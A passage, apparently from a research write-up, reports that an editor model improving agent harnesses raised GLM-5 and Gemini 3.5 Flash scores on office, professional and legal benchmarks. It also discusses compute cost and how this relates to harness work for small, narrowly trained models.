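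Both models improved on all three benchmarks of office, professional and legal work, whether they started in OpenCode or Codex. The largest gains were 11.5 points on office work and 11.8 on legal work. The same editing method can therefore help models from different families, and an editor from one family can improve the harness of a model from another.

Some of the gain may come from Claude Opus 4.8's own knowledge, which it can write into the harness. That can't explain all of it, because Xu and colleagues also report gains when the same model attempted the tasks and edited the harness. The method takes a lot of compute, since the model attempts each task four times, not counting the editor's work.

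These gains are consistent with Kim and colleagues' finding that a better harness helps little after training. Their small models were trained narrowly in one harness, while GLM-5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash are general models that can use new instructions. A company using a large general model can reasonably start by improving its harness, but one that plans to train a small model should settle on the tools and harness first.
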